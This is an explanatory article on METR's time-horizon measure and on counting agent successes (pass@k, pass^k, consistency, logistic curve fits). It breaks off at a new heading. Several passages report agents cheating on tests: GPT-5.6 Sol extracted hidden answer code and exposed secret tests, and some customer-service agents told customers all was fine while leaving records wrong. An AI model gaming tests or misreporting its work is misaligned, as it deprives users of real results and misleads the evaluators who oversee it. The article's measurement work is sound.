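# Measuring AI ability to complete long software and research tasks: why reliability thresholds matter for autonomy claims

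## What a time horizon is and how the tasks are timed

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the same work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems for risky capabilities. Their chart of horizons against model release dates is now regularly cited in arguments about AI investment and AI risk. A horizon always applies to a stated success rate, most often 50%, and readers who overlook the rate will usually overestimate what the number shows.

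Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had the longest measured time horizon at the start of 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described it as succeeding around half the time at software tasks that would take a software engineer about five hours. An agent built on the model might complete such a task on one run and fail on the next, even with the same starting files and instructions. Someone deciding whether to give the agent a five-hour task would therefore learn little from being told that it can or cannot do them.

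An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task in many steps. The *scaffold* is the software that supplies the tools and manages the steps. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model wrote one command, the scaffold executed it and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the model submitted an answer or hit its usage limit. A *human baseline* is the time skilled people take to do the same task, sometimes together with the share who succeed. The *reliability level* is the success rate that a measurement or claim requires.

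A *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which evaluators predict that an agent will succeed at a stated rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it formally. Let *p*(*t*) be the agent's chance of success on a random task that takes people time *t*, and assume that *p* falls as *t* grows. The horizon at success rate *q* is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = *q*. The 80% horizon, where *p*(*t*) = 0.8, is therefore always shorter than the 50% horizon, where *p*(*t*) = 0.5.

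### Why evaluators moved from scores to task length

The older way to report AI progress was a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who worked on the METR paper, said that models usually do badly on a new benchmark at first, then developers improve them until scores reach 100% or a ceiling imposed by errors in the benchmark. A harder benchmark then replaces it. Anyone comparing a 2017 model with a 2025 model therefore has scores from two different benchmarks and has to guess how much harder the second one was.

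Kwa and colleagues also complained that many benchmark tasks are artificial, and that some benchmark builders select questions that current models get wrong. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, were filtered using the best language models then available. A low score on such a test partly reflects this filtering, which makes models look worse relative to people than a neutral sample of questions would.

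Human time puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, an idea that predates METR's paper. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra related the computing power needed to train AI systems to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks that would make those systems transformative. In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed rating general AI by the span of work over which it outperforms most human experts. His "one-month AGI" would beat most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours for the task. In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues added measurements by timing people on a set of tasks, running models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks, and relating the models' success to human time.

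The time a task takes may not reflect its difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, gave a good counterexample. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, yet most people would call it harder. If evaluators time only people with the right training, the times don't reflect differences in how much knowledge the tasks require.

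Rein answered that METR wants to hold expertise fixed and look at duration. Ordinary benchmarks already track problems that fewer and fewer people can solve. By that standard, models looked like geniuses because they could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions, even though they still struggled with errands not much harder than booking a flight. He suggested that duration comes closer to capturing the number of actions a task requires, and so to something like agency. He called this speculative and admitted that some of METR's long tasks are hard mainly because of the knowledge they require.

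Across the full range of task lengths, human time is a good predictor of how hard a task is for AI systems, but it is a weaker one among shorter tasks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed a later, larger version of the data and found that the relation nearly flattens between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is only slightly harder for AI systems. In a 2026 METR note on the measure's limits, Kwa recalled that OpenAI had found no correlation between price and model success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should track engineers' hours fairly well. He wrote that he still did not know why.

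One way to avoid the problem is to stop using human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Nguyen and Fithian name as the main alternative, infers ability and difficulty from the pattern of results across many benchmarks, without tying them to an outside measure. It can therefore use far more data, but people outside the field can't interpret its unit. Hours of skilled work are a cruder unit that managers and regulators already understand.

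### Where the tasks come from

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve computers and code, and Rein gave three reasons for this on the AXRP podcast. The harms that worry METR most depend on AI ability in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers also concentrate their efforts on those fields. Finally, a program can check whether code works, but nobody has a program that reliably checks whether a short story is good. Rein accepted the objection that a measure built on the fields developers focus on overstates what AI systems can do elsewhere.

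The suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from sample files (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Repair a language model whose internal word representations are in scrambled order |
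| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files most likely contains a password |

HCAST covers most of the range that matters for current agents. Each task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. Its designers aimed for realistic work that a professional with a few years' experience could do, rather than the hardest possible tasks. One of the shortest tasks is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

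RE-Bench tasks are open-ended machine learning engineering problems in which an agent can keep improving its score until time runs out. METR needed SWAA's easier tasks to place GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the scale, because HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute and the oldest models fail nearly all of them. METR staff wrote 71 very short tasks for SWAA without running any model on them, then discarded five that more than one human tester had failed.

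METR has since enlarged the suite. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 others, generally because a description confused people, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring program had errors. Tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and tasks that are more open-ended.

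### How METR timed people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as contractors for HCAST and RE-Bench. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers.

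METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a custom web application because the ordinary set-up adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds of overhead, which is longer than a two-second task itself. In total, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of human work.

Most tasks had several attempts, and Nguyen and Fithian report that about four was typical in the later suite. To calculate a task's length, METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Suppose one tester finishes a task in an hour, another takes four hours, and a third gives up after six. The third tester's six hours are not counted, so the recorded length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. An ordinary average of the two successes would be two and a half hours.

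The human times are geometric means because completion times have a long tail. Some people take several times as long as others, and one slow tester would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted model success better. Kwa estimated for METR that ordinary averages would make the human times only about 25% longer.

RE-Bench fixes the time rather than the score. Testers had eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. The bar for an agent's success is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. These testers could use AI tools, which may have raised the bar somewhat.

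For some tasks, nobody produced a usable time. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks, based on how long informal quality-check runs took and on similar tasks that people had completed. Rein gave an example of a very hard task in which the agent must find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. This task probably had no usable time either, since he thought METR had only estimated its length.

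Estimates have become more common as the suite has grown. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the 228-task version have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Estimates are most common among the long tasks, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These tasks at the top of the scale separate one strong recent agent from another, and most of their times are expert estimates.

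Estimates of how long a task takes can be far off. Kwa and colleagues found evidence of this when checking another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted real bug reports by expected repair time. METR had contractors attempt four bugs that the annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Part of the gap arose because the annotators had in mind an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code, which the contractors lacked. An estimated length therefore depends heavily on the sort of person the estimator imagines doing the task.

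### What skews the human times

The largest bias in the measured lengths comes from whose time is measured. METR's testers start each task without prior context, whereas an employee fixing the same fault would remember earlier faults, know the code and have some sense of what the organisation wanted. Kwa and colleagues roughly estimated the difference by giving contractors several recent repair jobs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job, which began with an error message about a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A harder one took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes.

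These few cases come from one small codebase and don't justify applying the multiplier to other workplaces. METR also designs its benchmark tasks to need little background, which narrows the gap between newcomers and experienced staff. Even so, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its published figures, METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. A long-standing team member might do the equivalent job much faster.

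Reading time further inflates the measured length of short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The testers' skill shortens the measured times, since they were probably better than the average software engineer, though probably slower than the top engineers at an AI company.

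Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR left them out because many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme added to these failures, because contractors could guess quickly or give up and move on to a task with better expected earnings. But only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. Some of those failures must reflect real difficulty, so METR expects its ratings for long tasks to be too low.

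A side result shows how much the testers' failures matter. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the testers, as if each were a model, and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them to work for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because of the testers' incentives. If they are right, comparing an agent's horizon directly with a human's can mislead readers about which is more capable.

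A fairer treatment would count a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the way medical researchers handle patients who leave a trial early. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the failed attempts back and found that agents' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. When he assumed a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation he ran. He could not test the worrying possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers.

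So the biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel. "Five hours" in METR's sense roughly means five hours for a capable newcomer, counting only the attempts the newcomer finishes. An error that affects every task equally barely distorts a trend line spanning seconds to hours, but it matters much more for a safety claim that depends on whether an agent's horizon is above or below a specific number of hours.

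The tasks themselves introduce a bias that better timing would not remove, because they are self-contained and a program scores them. Kwa and colleagues note that no task involves working with or against other agents, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. To gauge how far the tasks differ from real work, they rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or irreversible errors. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

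Automatic scoring has a second consequence, which Kwa raised in his note for METR. Developers can train agents on any task that a program can score, and they train heavily on tasks of this kind. An agent may therefore be better at METR's five-hour tasks than at a five-hour job whose result a person has to judge.

### Common misreadings

According to METR, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for five hours, though the name suggests it. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial, and they have less to look up. An agent might finish a task that takes a person five hours in one hour, and running all night without accomplishing anything would not raise its horizon.

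By METR's definition, a task is a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts, so the lengths of separate tasks can't be added together. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could take one problem each and finish in an hour, and they could divide up a search for a few stray facts in an enormous text in the same way. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Length is informative because early decisions in such a task constrain later ones, and an unnoticed error in the first hour can ruin the work done in the fifth.

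A horizon also applies only to the kind of tasks used to measure it, and METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across the economy. According to Kwa's note for METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of around two hours on software at the time, but only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

The 50% could mean that the agent succeeds at half of the tasks, or that it succeeds half of the time at each of them. METR says the truth lies between the two. It reports that an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The five-hour task at the start of this section, which had one success and one failure, would belong to the mixed group. Many other tasks of the same length would have had two successes or two failures.

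### Three claims about autonomy

People who call an agent "autonomous" at some task may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

To claim that an agent has done a task once, one success is enough, provided that somebody has checked it. Checking takes work because agents sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. METR has several people review suspicious runs before it publishes a figure. A single verified success proves that the agent can do the task, but it gives almost no information about whether the next attempt will succeed.

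The claim that a model "usually does this" is about a rate, so supporting it takes repeated attempts on many tasks and a statement of which tasks "this" covers. METR makes six independent runs on each task. "Usually" stops being true at the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. For Opus 4.5, that length is about five hours, though the word would be fair for much shorter software tasks.

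A success rate, however carefully measured, cannot by itself establish that people can leave an AI to do a task, because that also depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone would notice it. In his note for METR, Kwa lists as a misreading the idea that a 50% horizon of some number of hours means people can delegate every shorter task. Where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, he thinks a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. An agent that gets nine scripts in ten right could be good help to a programmer whose tests catch the tenth, but it would be a poor choice for changing a payroll system if nobody looked at the results until payday.

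## Counting successes: once, on average, or every time

An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails the others can have the same success rate as one that succeeds unpredictably on every task. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by running each task several times, and how they count successes can change which agent looks better.

### How evaluators run the tests

METR staff first use a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for the new model, sometimes a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, and to fix problems that make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. They then run the agent on a separate, larger set of test tasks. If they tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, some of the improvement might come from quirks of those tasks and disappear on others.

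METR runs each test task six times independently, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task for the original 2025 paper. Each run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The runs also have to be isolated from one another. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office and customer service work and reset the company's records before every attempt, because a refund issued in one run could otherwise make the next run easier or impossible.

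Evaluators next classify each run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score rather than a pass or fail, so evaluators need a cut-off for success. For HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the target score they had set for the human testers.

Finally, METR checks the runs for cheating. Language models and keyword searches pick out some runs for human review, and staff flag others by hand. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR reports that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need repair.

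### Three ways to count

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent *n* times on a task and *c* of the runs succeed. The *average success rate* is *c*/*n*, averaged over all the tasks. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Evaluators average these over tasks too. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, the estimates for one task are:

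pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For example, say four runs out of six succeed. The six runs form 15 pairs. Both runs succeed in 6 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 14/15, or 93%. Squaring the observed rate of 4/6 would give 44% for pass^2, but this method overestimates it on average.

If the agent's true chance of success on a task, *p*, is known, the formulas simplify to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for pass@*k* and *p*^*k* for pass^*k*.

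Suppose agent A succeeds half the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 50%, and an evaluator who ran each task once could not tell them apart. Over six attempts, A has a pass@6 of 98.4% (1 − 0.5^6) and a pass^6 of 1.6% (0.5^6), while B scores 50% on both.

Which agent is better depends on the job. A mathematician with software that checks proofs would prefer A, since she can run it repeatedly and discard the proofs that fail. A shop that has learned which requests B can't handle would prefer B, because it can send those requests to a person and trust B with the rest.

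Pass^k describes repeated attempts at the same task, though people sometimes read it as the chance of completing *k* different tasks without a mistake. If each agent got six different tasks picked at random from a large set, A and B would each have a 1.6% chance of completing all six. B has an advantage only when a task is repeated, or when someone can tell in advance which tasks B can do.

### Where pass^k comes from and what it has shown

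Developers of code-writing models already used pass@k when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. Pass@k made sense for code because automatic tests can pick out the one working program among several attempts. In customer service, an agent usually gets one attempt at a customer's problem, and the next customer with the same problem should get the same outcome.

In τ-bench, a language model played a customer whose request, such as returning a water bottle, stayed the same across runs while the wording of the conversation varied. The agent had to look up the order, follow store policy and update the shop's database. It passed if the final database was correct and its replies contained the information the customer needed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, passed about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row (pass^8) was only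 about 25%.

The drop is large, but much smaller than it would be if every task were equally hard for GPT-4o. An agent with a 61% chance of passing each task would have a pass^8 of only 2%. GPT-4o therefore passed a sizeable group of tasks nearly every time, much as agent B does.

Newer models show the same pattern. *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports pass^3 for several models on τ-bench's successor. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks, which involve filling in a spreadsheet from a client's financial records. Li and colleagues did the most runs, with 20 on each of 507 tasks. The last column below is the average success rate raised to the power *k*, which is what pass^k would be if all the tasks were equally hard for the model.

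| Source | Model | *k* | Average | pass^*k* | pass^*k* if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, retail | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| *GRADUS* | GPT-5.2 | 3 | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| *GRADUS* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 67% | 48% | under 0.1% |

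The figures for different *k* aren't comparable, since three successes in a row are much easier to get than twenty. But within one benchmark, pass^k can distinguish models with similar averages. A model that the *GRADUS* researchers trained by reinforcement learning averaged 89%, close to Opus 4.5's 90%, but its pass^3 was four points lower.

The way successes are counted can even reverse a ranking. *Bank-World (2026)* ran models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for a Claude Opus model. But the Gemini model passed no task all eight times, while the Opus model passed six tasks every time.

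### What repeated runs say about retries and failures

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on roughly a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes that it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks.

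| | Agent A | Agent B | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
| pass@6 | 98.4% | 50% | about 67% |
| pass^6 | 1.6% | 50% | about 33% |
| Chance of success after one success on the same task | 50% | 100% | about 83% |
| Chance of success after one failure on the same task | 50% | 0% | about 17% |

The last two rows matter most to someone using the agent. With GPT-5's pattern, one success at a task is good evidence that the agent can do it again, though a repeat run still fails one time in six. A retry after a failure usually fails too, whereas it would work half the time if the runs were independent coin tosses.

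"Every time" here only means in all six runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may still occasionally fail some of the tasks in its first third.

Two models in Huang and colleagues' auditing results resemble A and B. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same average, at 29% and 28%. In task counts calculated from the published results, Kimi K3 passed 26 of the 45 tasks at least once, but none all eight times, and never passed the other 19. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 8 tasks all eight times and 12 others between one and seven times, and never passed the remaining 25. After a success, Gemini's chance of passing the same task again was about 80%, compared with 59% for Kimi. After a failure, the chance of passing on a second try was about 8% for Gemini and 17% for Kimi.

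Eight attempts doubled Kimi's success rate to 58%, but only if someone could pick out a successful attempt. For an audit, a qualified person would have to check up to eight spreadsheets, which could easily take longer than doing the audit themselves. Retries take less human effort in programming because tests do this checking.

Some failures also can't be undone by trying again, because a real company's database, unlike a test database, isn't reset between runs. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the company's records. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent made successful changes but left the records in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the customer that everything was fine.

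Differences between tasks are useful if people can predict them. In the auditing tests, auditors' estimates of how long the work would take a person were a good guide to pass rates. Average pass rates ranged from 4% to 17% on the three kinds of spreadsheet estimated at six hours or more, and from 52% to 95% on the five kinds estimated at six hours or less. A firm could have used the estimates to decide which work to keep for its staff.

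Switching to another model after a failure may help less than hoped. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

The mixture also determines whether evaluators should spend their money on repeat runs or on more tasks. Six runs of agent A on one task are as informative about its average success rate as single runs on six tasks. Agent B always gets the same result on a given task, so five of those six runs would be wasted. METR's suite has few long tasks, and running them more often can't fully make up for that.

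### Taking the best of several attempts: RE-Bench

For tasks that are scored rather than passed or failed, the counterpart of pass@k is *best-of-k*, the highest score an agent gets in *k* runs. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR used it in 2024 to compare agents with people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems.

Agents and people had the same total time but could divide it differently. An agent with a two-hour budget could make four half-hour attempts and keep the best result. For people, a 32-hour budget meant taking the best result from four separate eight-hour attempts.

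Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents of 2024 made quick progress and then gained little from additional time, while the experts kept improving. The two-hour result was accurate, but reporting it alone would have badly misled readers about day-long research work.

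Best-of-k was reasonable here because an engineer trying to speed up a program can measure each version and keep the fastest. METR's time horizons don't use best-of-k. When Kwa and colleagues included RE-Bench in their suite, they compared each run separately with the human bar, so one excellent run didn't make up for several poor ones.

### Scoring choices that move the result

How an evaluator treats cheating can matter more than any of the counting rules. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code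 that revealed the secret tests.

METR published the 50% horizon under three different treatments.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A horizon this high depends heavily on the few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval around 71 hours.

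Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for a claim about useful work, since an agent that steals the answer leaves the user without a working program. For a claim about danger, it may be too generous to the developer, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, METR relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond others of the time.

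All this depends on finding the cheating. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system found many cases by reading GPT-5's reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would probably have missed some and reported a higher horizon.

Failures can be misleading as well. If an agent hits its token limit while still making progress, the failure reflects the limit more than the agent's ability. METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 41 minutes when staff excluded failures they considered spurious. That change is much smaller than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would put GPT-5 over the limit in a safety rule set at two and a half hours.

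To measure the effect of a larger budget, Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. Its pass rate rose from 24% at the lowest level to 71% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.32 to $8.27. In the main comparison, which used the medium level, GPT-6 Astra passed 44% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69%. Opus 5.5 was clearly better at roughly the same cost, but the 44% understates the most that GPT-6 Astra could do.

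Partial credit makes results look better still. On the auditing tasks, Opus 5.5 met 96% of the individual requirements, but it met every requirement of a task in 69% of runs, and it met every requirement in all eight runs on 44% of the tasks.

Choosing the scaffold with the highest score can inflate the result through luck alone. Suppose an evaluator tests three equally good scaffolds, and chance typically moves each score by about three percentage points. The highest score will on average be about two and a half points too high. Picking the best scaffold separately for each task is worse, because it amounts to reporting pass@3 as if it were an average. METR guards against both problems by using separate tasks for development, provided staff don't change the scaffold after seeing the test results.

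### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that evaluators should report consistency alongside accuracy. The Princeton University team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files.

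They measure *outcome consistency* by averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² over tasks, where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if they split about evenly. With enough runs, agent A would score 0 and agent B would score 1. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks.

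Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random. Results still differed between runs, because tiny rounding differences in the computation, which depend on things like how busy the server is, can change the model's output.

They also measured how well agents coped with reworded instructions and technical faults, and how well they predicted their own success. They averaged these measures with consistency to get an overall reliability score. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

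An agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score of 1, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why some models appeared more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. The score also depends partly on accuracy, because an agent that averages 95% must score at least 0.81, however its failures are spread. With only five runs per task, agent A would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

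Faulty tasks can also distort the results. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, a competent agent may fail every time and appear unable to do the task.

Users can't tell from consistency alone which tasks will fail, so the team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but this is of limited help because an agent that is right 70% of the time could answer "70" after every task without warning of any particular failure. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

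## Fitting the curve and reading off horizons at 50% and 80%

METR fits a curve to an agent's success rates on separate tasks, relating its chance of success to how long a task takes a human, then reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the curve.

### The logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues used a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often fit to outcomes with only two values, such as success and failure. Let *t* be the human time for a task, *T50* the agent's 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve. The agent's chance of success is:

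*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T50*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *T50*, the term in brackets is 1 + 1, so the chance of success is one half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (*T50*/*t*)^*b*, so doubling the length of a task always divides the odds by 2^*b*. The larger *b* is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which the agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

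An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (*T50*/*T80*)^*b* equal to 4 and solving for the 80% horizon gives:

*T80* = *T50* / 4^(1/*b*)

For any other success rate *q*, replace the 4 with *q*/(1 − *q*).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 300 minutes and an 80% horizon of 60 minutes. The ratio is 5, so 4^(1/*b*) = 5 and *b* = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The curve then gives the agent's chance of success at any other task length.

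| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 64% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 36% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

People might describe this agent as able to do five-hour tasks. It would fail about one in eight tasks that take a person half an hour and complete one in five that take 25 hours.

Fitting the curve means finding the values of *T50* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A failure lowers this likelihood a lot if the curve put the chance of success at 95%, but only a little if it put the chance at 30%. A few unexpected failures on short tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which changes the horizons even if the agent's results on long tasks stay the same.

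METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. It sorts tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Kwa and colleagues found that the curve fitted fairly well, apart from a jump in success rates between the very short SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. A smooth curve cannot reproduce that jump. The two sets differ in more than length, since SWAA tasks need only a single step.

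### Why 50% is the easiest level to estimate

The curve is steepest at 50% when length is on a logarithmic scale, so an error in the measured success rate moves the horizon least there. If the measured success rate in the example were five percentage points too low or too high, the 50% horizon would be about 240 or 380 minutes instead of 300, an error of roughly a quarter. The 80% horizon would be about 40 or 84 minutes instead of 60, an error of a third or more.

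Chance errors tend to be slightly smaller at 80% than at 50%. With 100 independent runs, the typical error is four percentage points at a true success rate of 80% and five at 50%. This only partly offsets the difference in the curve's steepness.

The 80% horizon depends on both the 50% horizon and *b*, so evaluators have to estimate both accurately to report it. If the agent's 50% horizon were still 300 minutes but *b* were 0.76 instead of 0.86, its 80% horizon would be 48 minutes. If *b* were 0.96, it would be 71 minutes.

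Faulty tasks also lower the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. Suppose one task in ten, at every length, has a broken scoring program that no agent can satisfy. An agent would then need to succeed on 89% of the working tasks to reach 80% overall. The example agent's measured 80% horizon would drop from 60 minutes to 27, while its 50% horizon would drop from 300 minutes to about 230. METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it publishes no 99% horizon.

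These are all reasons of measurement. They have no bearing on how often an agent has to succeed before it is useful or dangerous.

### The ratio of 50% to 80% horizons

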